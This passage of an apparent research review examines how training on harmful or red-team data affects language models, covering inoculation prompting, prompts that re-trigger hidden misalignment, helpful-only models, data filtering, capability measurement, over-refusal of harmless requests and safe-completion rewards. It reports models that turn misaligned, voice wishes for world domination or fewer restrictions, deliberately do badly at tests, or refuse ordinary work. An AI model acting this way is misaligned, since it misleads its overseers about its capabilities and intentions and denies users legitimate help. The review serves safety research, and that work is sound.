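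Betley and colleagues also found early signs that framing could limit the spread of misalignment. In one control dataset, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data showed no broad misalignment in the standard tests. The researchers reasoned that giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for doesn't imply bad intentions.

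This result is compatible with Enkhbayar's because the two studies measured different things. The warnings did little to stop the model from writing insecure code, while the teaching requests seemed to stop bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. In the training examples, the developer includes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

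In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. This normally taught the model both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three cases. For the insecure code, a more specific prompt that mentioned errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that left out the errors did not, so the instruction has to describe the problem.

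The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer more likely even before training. If an insult has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request, training pushes its score up by 0.98, in the units used earlier. If an instruction to be cruel has already raised the probability to 0.7, the push is only 0.3, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

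Tan and colleagues tested this explanation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained it to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then trained it further on Spanish answers in capitals. When these further examples included "You are Bob", the model picked up less of a habit of answering in Spanish. Including "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

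Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied narrower faults, including flattery and code that passes only the visible tests. In the case closest to red-team data, they trained Qwen 2 7B on 24,000 persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. They tried five instructions to be abusive in training, and four of them made the model's later replies less abusive than ordinary training followed by a safety reminder did. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the model that judged them scored polite replies higher.

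The instructions that most strongly drew out the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked best, as the explanation predicts. But wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The method seems to suppress mainly what the instruction describes. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt still learned the narrow habits in their data, such as writing insecure code, and showed them without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues described the narrow fault in their instructions and reduced it. A developer who wants to prevent both the narrow fault and general malice has to know what is wrong with the data.

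Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculated models can still misbehave under some prompts. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code. Wichers and colleagues tested six models and found that inoculation made two of them more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied with more harmful requests in general. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding refusals to the training data to counter this.

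Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden misalignment after inoculation, after mixing harmful data with harmless data, and after further training on harmless data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the inoculation result with smaller models trained on bad advice. The table shows how often models from the two studies gave misaligned answers.

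| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% | Request framed as class material |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Instruction to answer in a code template |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0 | 0.4% | Instruction to answer in a code template |
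| Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice, inoculated | 1.2% | 48.1% | The inoculation prompt |

Later training on ordinary chats nearly removed the problem, but mixing one-tenth ordinary chat into the insecure code mostly hid it. The teaching cue had almost no effect in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%, so its effect may depend on the model.

In some of the 48.1%, the model may simply be obeying the inoculation prompt, which is an instruction to be malicious. But obedience can't explain misaligned answers under harmless prompts. After Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not.

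In another of their experiments, inoculation made the behaviour stronger in one setting than it was without inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as his favourite composer, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same answer format as the 90 examples, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when that prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

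A prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to its effect. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's hidden state after each test prompt with its average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for hidden states and −0.24 for text. These are only correlations, in two sizes of one model family, but a developer could use the hidden-state measure to look for risky prompts before release.

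Standard safety tests will probably miss this kind of misalignment unless the testers know what was in the training data. None of these experiments used red-team transcripts. If the pattern holds for such transcripts, the cues could include their jailbreak wording, which attackers are likely to try.

An inoculation prompt may become a weaker cue for misalignment when the model itself wrote the harmful training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. With the prompt present at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 6.3% to 3.1% when the same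 training answers included written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning explains that the user wants a wrong answer.

### Models trained to comply

Helpful-only training deliberately uses harmful answers. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) found that it often affects more than a model's compliance with harmful requests. Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, sometimes gave answers that suggested crimes in response to ordinary questions or expressed a wish for world domination. A helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and the wishes it expressed were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more.

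The researchers also trained three models of their own on examples of complying with harmful requests, mixed with maths problems. These models showed some misalignment too, usually more as training continued. The same amount of harmless fine-tuning had no such effect, so the harmful examples seem to have caused it.

Most of the existing helpful-only models complied with harmful requests even when a system prompt instructed them to refuse. A label in the prompt can therefore fail to control a model's behaviour if the model has been trained to comply regardless.

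To address this, the researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only assistant should behave and why. They trained models on questions about it, and some also on invented documents based on it. The models still complied with harmful requests by default, but they were less misaligned on other subjects and better at refusing when instructed to in the system prompt.

The researchers looked for hidden triggers by having these models answer harmful requests before questions about seeking power. The models trained on the documents became slightly more misaligned but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. Informal searches found no reliable trigger. This is encouraging, but researchers can easily miss a trigger if they don't know what it looks like.

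The results also matter for capability tests that use helpful-only models. When good results would have interfered with a goal in its system prompt, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at simple arithmetic more often than the standard version did. Training on the invented documents also made other models do this more often. If a helpful-only model did the same in a test of dangerous skills, the developer would underestimate what the model could do.

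### Abilities the model doesn't yet have

Inoculation prompting depends on an instruction that can draw out the unwanted behaviour before training, and no instruction can do that if the model isn't yet capable of the behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on French answers written in a cipher, which shifted each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher.

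Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. Without protection, the quality of the decoded answers rose from close to 0 after 5,000 examples to above 0.2 after 50,000. The method also failed on hate speech in a safety-trained model, because the model refused the inoculation prompt's instruction to write it. This could be a serious limitation, since the models developers most want to protect will often refuse such instructions.

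Riché and colleagues propose storing the unwanted ability in weights that the developer can remove. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They freeze this adapter and leave it attached while they train a new one on the mixed data. Before release, they discard the frozen adapter. The model trained this way learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher. The method resembles the removable modules for dangerous subjects described earlier, and it also requires the developer to collect examples of the harm.

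The simplest version of the method left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach. The results across nine tests were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were overall.

A warning on a page of unfamiliar chemistry would probably have the same weakness as the inoculation prompt in the cipher test. An instruction can't make a model produce facts it doesn't have, so the warning wouldn't make those facts any less surprising to the model, and training would push the model towards them almost as hard as it would without the warning.

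## Whether findings about toxic language carry over to dangerous knowledge

A model can write an insult with words it already has, but to give instructions for a weapon it needs facts that it may lack. This difference could explain an apparent conflict in the evidence on pretraining data. The studies in which harmful text made models safer, such as Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, measured toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance*, which makes the strongest case for filtering, measured knowledge of biology. A developer's red-team records probably contain both toxic language and dangerous knowledge, so it matters which findings apply to which records.

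### Propensity and knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the two sets of findings concern different kinds of harmful behaviour. Some harmful behaviours, such as toxicity and attempts to comply with harmful requests, are propensities, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way that don't require precise facts. Others depend on precise knowledge, such as scientific or engineering facts, which comes from a small part of the training data. On this hypothesis, exposure can help with propensities because a model may have to understand a behaviour to avoid it, while filtering works for knowledge because a model can't easily reconstruct a precise fact once the few documents that contain it are gone.

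The team call this speculation, and they devised it to explain results they already had. They ran one test, using two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models in several ways, then had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

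Filtering did little against an attacker who could retrain the model. After training on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model and its variants with added defences were only slightly more resistant on average than the unfiltered ones. Against prompts that contained examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, they were substantially more vulnerable. The team also trained the models on harmful answers rewritten to be plausible but wrong, hoping they would respond to harmful requests with useless answers. This was largely ineffective, and circuit breaking worked much better.

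The result with example prompts is the best support for the hypothesis. Examples in a prompt can show a model how to comply but can't supply facts they don't contain. In the biology experiments, filtering made models more resistant to attacks through the prompt, except when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Still, the two sets of experiments differ in more than their subject. The biology models were four times as large and used different data, filters and tests. A cleaner test would remove toxic text from one copy of a model's training data and dangerous biology from another, train a model on each, and attack both models in the same ways.

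### Later evidence

Rathi and Radford's work on medicine supports the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. Before refusal training, their word-filtered models readily answered health questions, but filtering had removed most of the knowledge needed to answer them correctly. Their answers were about ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

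*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* is more sceptical, arguing that harmless data can still support a harmful task.

The evidence for the half of the hypothesis about propensities is more mixed. Tice and colleagues tested whether models would choose misaligned actions, which is a propensity, so under the hypothesis filtering shouldn't have helped much. But on questions for which they had written no matching documents, filtering out discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 22%. Extra documents about misaligned AI had a benefit after later training, which fits the hypothesis better.

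So filtering can reduce some propensities, at least before later training. Tice and colleagues suggest combining selective filtering with added examples of good behaviour and better context for existing discussions of misalignment. Their example of something to filter is detailed discussion of how developers monitor models' reasoning, which is closer to knowledge than to a propensity.

Two international reviews describe a similar pattern but divide the cases differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, write that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts broad domains of knowledge with narrower behaviours. Both reviews summarise existing research, so they add little independent support. The choice of distinction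 matters because a long fraud campaign is complex but may need no specialist facts, while a single fact about a pathogen is narrow and could be very dangerous.

### Hard cases

Writing malware takes both coding skill and factual knowledge. An AI developer could filter descriptions of particular security flaws out of the training data, but the skill comes largely from ordinary code, which no developer would give up. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of an ability useful for both legitimate work and attacks. A model that reads code well may also find a flaw that no training document describes.

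Text about security is also spread across many documents. *RedSage* (2026) describes a language model specialised in cybersecurity, whose developers used a classifier to collect security text from the web. After they mixed in general educational pages at a 30% ratio, they had about 52 million documents. Much of this text is presumably defensive or harmless, so the total is a poor guide to how many pages would help an attacker. But it suggests that removing the subject would be a much bigger job than removing a few thousand sensitive papers. Filtering is therefore likely to protect less against help with malware than against help with pathogens.

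Writing fraud scripts mostly takes fluency. A model that has learned from real correspondence to write a polite message from a real bank can also write one from a fake bank. Filtering known scams out of the training data wouldn't remove that ability, and it might make scams harder for the model to recognise. So far, producing fraud scripts looks like a matter of the model's propensity.

But some scripts work better than others. If a developer trained a model to imitate scripts that had fooled people, the model could learn which appeals are persuasive and when to make them. It would then be more capable of harm even though it had learned no precise facts. The hypothesis doesn't obviously account for this kind of skill, and an exam on facts about fraud wouldn't detect it. A developer would have to test the model's scripts on simulated targets, as Anthropic does with influence campaigns.

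A third difficulty is that a model may infer a missing fact from harmless science. The clearest measurements come from models of proteins rather than language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested how closely models' rankings of mutation effects matched laboratory results, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without viral proteins. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 13% to 60%, so it is very uncertain, but some of the improvement clearly came from non-viral data.

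In the larger models, filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. This may be because stability follows rules that all proteins share. By analogy, a language model might recover facts that follow from general principles more easily than facts researchers found by trial and error.

Larger filtered models had more knowledge of viral proteins than smaller filtered ones, but they also fell further behind unfiltered models of their own size. Filtering can therefore become more effective relative to an unfiltered model even as the filtered model becomes more capable, and for safety, that absolute capability matters more. Language models might close more of the gap because, unlike these protein models, they can reason through intermediate steps.

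### Measuring harmful capability

Refusals can hide a model's ability completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then trained it to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored higher than human experts (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They attribute the gains from this training partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability.

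If a refusal scores zero, a model's average score on a set of harmful tasks is

$$S = w\,c,$$

where $w$ is the share of tasks it attempts and $c$ is its average score on those attempts. Refusal-boundary data could lower $w$ and raise $c$ at the same time. To measure $c$ properly, testers have to bring $w$ close to 1. Otherwise they see only the tasks the model was willing to attempt, which may be the easiest or the least harmful.

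A developer could separate the two effects with a four-cell experiment. Two copies of a model receive the same basic refusal training, and one also trains on red-team data that contains harmful answers. The developer tests both copies, gives both the same further training to remove their refusals, and tests them again. The scores below are invented and are out of 100.

| Training | Tasks attempted before removing refusals | Score with refusals present | Score with refusals removed |
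|---|---|---|---|
| Without red-team data | 20% | 8 | 40 |
| With red-team data | 5% | 3 | 60 |

If every attempt by the model to answer counts as a successful attack, training on the red-team data cut the attack success rate from 20% to 5%. The average score with refusals included also fell, from 8 to 3. By both measures, the training made the model safer. But when neither copy refuses, the one trained on the data scores 60 and the other scores 40, so the training also made the model considerably more capable of harm.

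Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how the developer releases the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a capable model with strong refusals may be safe enough to offer as a restricted service, but is clearly unsafe to release with open weights. The red-team data in the invented example might therefore help a company that keeps its weights private and secure, but would be a bad choice for one that publishes them.

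### Making the comparison fair

The copy without red-team data should train on an equal amount of harmless material, since any fine-tuning can change test results. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned some models on harmful agent actions and others on benign ones. Both groups' scores changed by comparable amounts on WMDP, the set of exams that includes the biology test in *Deep Ignorance*. Without the benign group, a developer could easily have attributed the whole change to the harmful actions.

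Removing the refusals can also distort the result. If the examples used to remove them contain answers about the tested subject, both copies will learn those answers and the difference between them will shrink. Examples from other subjects avoid this problem, provided that the willingness to answer carries over to the tested subject. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. But Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some models as having no guardrails when they still refused requests. The developer should therefore check that both copies attempt nearly every question, and look for signs that either is deliberately doing badly.

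Because safety training can damage general reasoning, a model could learn dangerous facts from red-team data and still score lower on harmful tasks. Testing both copies on harmless tasks that need similar skills would help reveal this. If red-team data lowered the harmless score by 10 points and left the harmful score unchanged, the data may well have taught the model something harmful.

Choosing a test is probably the hardest part. Multiple-choice questions are convenient because even safety-trained models answer them. Bowen and colleagues gave commercial models about 400 chemistry questions from WMDP and found almost no refusals. But as *Token Buncher* (2025) points out, much of WMDP is benign specialist knowledge, such as methods for screening DNA orders, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a dangerous task.

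Asking for written answers comes closer to testing the real concern, but models then start refusing again. Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the chemistry questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a classifier labelled unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and three other models complied with 10 to 15%. Those four models are now old, but safety-trained models are still most likely to refuse the tests that best measure harmful capability, so testers need versions of both copies that will comply. To grade the answers, testers could run malware in a sealed environment, but they would need experts to judge whether a biology plan would work.

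### Existing before-and-after measurements

Few published studies measure dangerous knowledge before and after safety training on harmful answers. None seems to have filled all four cells of the design, but the closest results each cover part of it.

*Deep Ignorance* reports biology scores for two models before and after the training that turned them into assistants. OLMo-2 7B went from 67.3% to 66.4% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and Gemma-3 4B went from 61.0% to 63.9%. On the version with the answer options hidden, both rose by about 2 points. These small changes suggest that ordinary assistant training adds little of this knowledge. But that training has many parts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of harmful answers. They also don't show whether either model got better at using its knowledge.

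Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to be helpful-only and found that refusals fell sharply while accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed about the same. This supports using helpful-only models to measure capability. It doesn't show whether the original safety training had raised or lowered that capability, because there was no matching model without that training.

Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing whether the amount of data matters once models are willing to answer. They trained two models of similar general ability to comply in the same way. OpenAI had halved the biology datasets for one, gpt-oss, but not for the other, o4-mini. They found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data therefore seems to have made little difference, but the models differed in other ways, and the halved data was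 pretraining text rather than refusal-boundary data.

*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) measured models before and after preference training for safety, but it tested whether they recognized hidden hazards. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 before training, 0.49 after training on one dataset and 0.30 after training on another. The paper describes models that became very sensitive to openly malicious requests but still overlooked dangerous consequences. If training can make a model more sensitive to bad intentions while weakening its recognition of hazards, the effect of training on harmful capability could be hard to predict from refusal rates.

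Developers already have data suited to the missing experiment. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes preference pairs in which the rejected answer to a harmful prompt is an unsafe output, sometimes obtained with a jailbreak. Five open-source models wrote the answers, so some could contain facts that the model in training lacks. A developer could train one model on these pairs and another on the same pairs with each unsafe answer replaced by a poor one that contains no harmful detail, such as a rude or confused refusal. If the first model did better at harmful tasks once both were willing to attempt them, the harmful details would be the likely cause.

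## How finely the boundary can be drawn, and what it costs in refused harmless requests

Plenty of the data used to teach models what to refuse contains no harmful answers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* used only harmful requests with safe responses, and a few hundred of these examples changed the models' behaviour. But clearly harmful requests leave much of the boundary undefined. A model could learn to refuse every request for a bomb recipe and answer every request for a soup recipe without learning whether to answer a question about fireworks. Developers therefore add examples closer to the boundary, and most of the useful ones are harmless requests with helpful answers.

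### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Fine-tuning strengthens any pattern that predicts the training answers, including superficial ones. Suppose 30 requests in a refusal dataset contain the word "kill" and no request in the ordinary data does. The model can predict those 30 refusals from that word alone. Training doesn't require it to distinguish between things the user might want to kill, so it may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

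Suppose the developer adds 30 harmless requests that contain "kill", with helpful answers. A model that relies on the word alone can then do no better than give refusal a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 on each choice between refusing and answering. To lower the loss further, it has to use the rest of the request. Adding 20,000 requests about cooking and grammar wouldn't have this effect, because they don't contain the word.

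Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They use "refusal triggers" to mean the harmless parts of a harmful request that a model learns to associate with refusing. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm, and kept only the rewrites it was willing to answer. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

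The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had already removed. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless data had four times the weight of the refusals in the loss, it still refused 71%. It refused fewer of the looser paraphrases, but still refused 45% of the loosest, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet.

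The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The first three columns of figures show how often the model refused harmless requests, and the last shows how often it failed to refuse harmful ones.

| Training | Everyday requests | School maths | Harmless requests that sound harmful | Attack success rate (SORRY-Bench) |
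|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and 22,000 generic examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better than the generic data with about 1% as much harmless data, seemingly because they were similar to the harmful requests. When the researchers replaced them with looser paraphrases, refusals of everyday requests rose to between 55% and 60%, about the same as with the generic data. The attack success rate also fell to around 4%, so training on the closest examples had made the model somewhat less safe than training on the paraphrases.

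Ordinary mixtures of refusals and instructions don't usually produce anything like the 96% refusal rate on school maths problems, so the training was probably unusually heavy on refusals, which would exaggerate the benefit of matched data. With reinforcement learning, neither mixture led the model to refuse any maths problems. Generic data still led it to refuse more of the harmless requests that sound harmful (98%, compared with 57% for matched data), but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was higher with matched data (25%, compared with 8% for generic data).

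Xue and colleagues write that their method makes a model refuse less often than it did before training, but by most of their own figures it refuses more often. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a useless answer to a harmful request counted as a successful attack, and an unusually worded refusal counted as an answer.

### Pairs of nearly identical requests

A developer can draw a boundary inside a single subject by pairing harmful requests with harmless rewrites. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with politics in *Safety for Whom?*. They had in mind products such as a civics tutor, which should answer factual questions about an election but might have to refuse requests for propaganda. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the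 model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious.

Initial training on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on new requests of this kind from 9% to 85%. The effect carried over to other subjects, with unsafe answers on three general tests falling from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which merely sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%, so the model had apparently become reluctant to answer in general.

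In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests, each made by rewriting a harmful one from the training data. The model wrote its own answers to them. On these examples, training used a different loss from the one for refusals. At each position in the text, it was

$$\sum_v p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the next word $v$, and $p(v)$ is the probability from the model in training. The loss is zero when the two models agree on every word. These examples therefore teach the model to keep answering as it did before, while the refusals change its behaviour on nearby requests.

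The researchers tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. For 1,000 requests of each kind, that means:

| | Without harmless pair data | With harmless pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 329 | 42 |
| Harmful requests refused | 919 | 877 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 81 | 123 |

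The harmless examples prevented nearly 290 mistaken refusals and let through 42 more harmful requests, a ratio of about seven to one. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, including the examples is worthwhile if answering one harmful request does less damage than refusing seven harmless ones. If harmless requests near the boundary were ten times as common as harmful ones, the threshold would be about seventy refusals.

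Most developers would probably accept either ratio for one-sided political essays, but they might accept neither for help with a pathogen, because the number of harmful requests that got past the model rose by half.

The fall in refusals of harmless requests is much better established than the exact size of the fall in refusals of harmful ones. Changing the random seed moved refusals of harmless requests by up to 6.5 percentage points, far less than the 29-point improvement. It moved refusals of harmful requests by up to 3 points in some runs, only slightly less than the 4-point fall. A comparison with a slightly different dataset gave similar results in two models. Mistaken refusals fell from 53% to 5% in Qwen3-8B and from 82% to 29% in a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, while correct refusals fell by 3 to 4 points in each.

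The pairs sharpened the boundary only locally. In that second comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts both with and without the pair data. To reduce those refusals, López-Ávila and colleagues needed another dataset of nearly 12,000 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as "shoot" in a question about games or "liquidate assets" in one about finance. A developer would probably need separate boundary data for each sensitive subject, and some of it would have to cover wording that appears in many subjects.

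The model may have learned another surface cue, the grammar of the request. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless request is a factual question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something, so a model could separate them without recognising propaganda. A harder test would include instructions to write a neutral summary and questions that invite a one-sided answer.

Refusals close to the boundary can be difficult to collect. The researchers produced theirs by telling Qwen3-8B to refuse and checking its responses with a classifier. In one version of the dataset, about 8,000 of 40,000 requests failed the check, mostly because the model hadn't refused. Dropping these might remove the most informative examples. After repeated attempts with stronger instructions, only 79 still failed, though the researchers don't claim that the recovered examples produced a better model.

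The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with harmless answers, nearly all written by the model itself. It included no harmful answers and is unlikely to have taught the model new facts about causing harm, except through the requests. In a more technical subject, the harmless answers would need more care, since even safety advice can contain dangerous facts.

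### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some requests can't be sorted cleanly into allowed and disallowed, because a professional and a criminal could ask for the same thing in the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of someone who wants the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full, but it refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. Its decision depended on the wording, even though the information was equally dangerous both times.

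OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, starts with fine-tuning on three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a subject but doesn't forbid it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines and suggests something else. For example, a policy for illicit behaviour allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but calls for a refusal when the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

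Reinforcement learning comes next. One grader scores each answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety $s$ from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. The reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The scores below are invented to show how the reward works for the pyrotechnics question.

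| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full electrical specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests safety standards and a licensed technician | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The full specifications get no reward, however helpful they are, and a bare refusal gets little. But the highest reward goes to an answer that breaks the policy slightly. Because the two scores are multiplied, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety. A stricter safety grader would prevent this. If it gave the last answer a safety score of 0.6, the reward would be 0.48, less than that of the refusal with alternatives.

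OpenAI compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. It used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT users and graded four answers to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

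Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this gain comes from the scale, since a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers useful alternatives can score 3.

The new model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe. A multiplied reward could encourage failures of this kind, although the paper doesn't test whether it caused these.

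The released models differed more. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Those two models also differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

OpenAI also graded how harmful the remaining failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This share can fall just because a model adds many mild failures, but GPT-5 Thinking was also substantially safer overall on these prompts. In the controlled pair, both models were equally safe on biology, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

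Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic graders. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared the controlled pair's answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained on refusals, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe.

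### Whether partial answers teach a model more about harm

Training a model on safe completions could plausibly improve its grasp of explosives, malware and viruses, because it writes about those subjects and gets a higher reward when it does so helpfully. A model trained to refuse writes much the same few sentences whatever the subject.

This training probably doesn't teach the model many new facts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so training mostly changes how likely it is to use what it already knows. The fine-tuning examples come from another model and could supply a few new facts, but a grader removes the unsafe examples.

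It is harder to rule out that this training teaches harmful skills. To write the most helpful answer the policy allows, a model has to work out which details would make the answer dangerous. Both graders score only the final answer, so a reasoning model could work through the dangerous version in its private reasoning, leave it out of the answer and receive full reward. Repeated over many training examples, this might make the model better at the forbidden task as well as at withholding the results.

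It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because OpenAI measured what its models wrote with their safety training in place, not what they could do without it. The controlled pair would suit the comparison described earlier, in which testers remove both models' refusals before measuring harmful capability. I expect the difference would be small, because the models differ only in their safety training and neither learns from outside experts' answers.

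Partial answers have another risk that doesn't depend on learning. The reward applies to one answer at a time, so a patient user could collect several acceptable answers and combine them. A bare refusal gives that user less information to combine.

### How current models balance the two

Older tests of over-refusal have become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are too high to separate the best models. A small model can still fail it badly after careless fine-tuning, as Qwen3-8B did.

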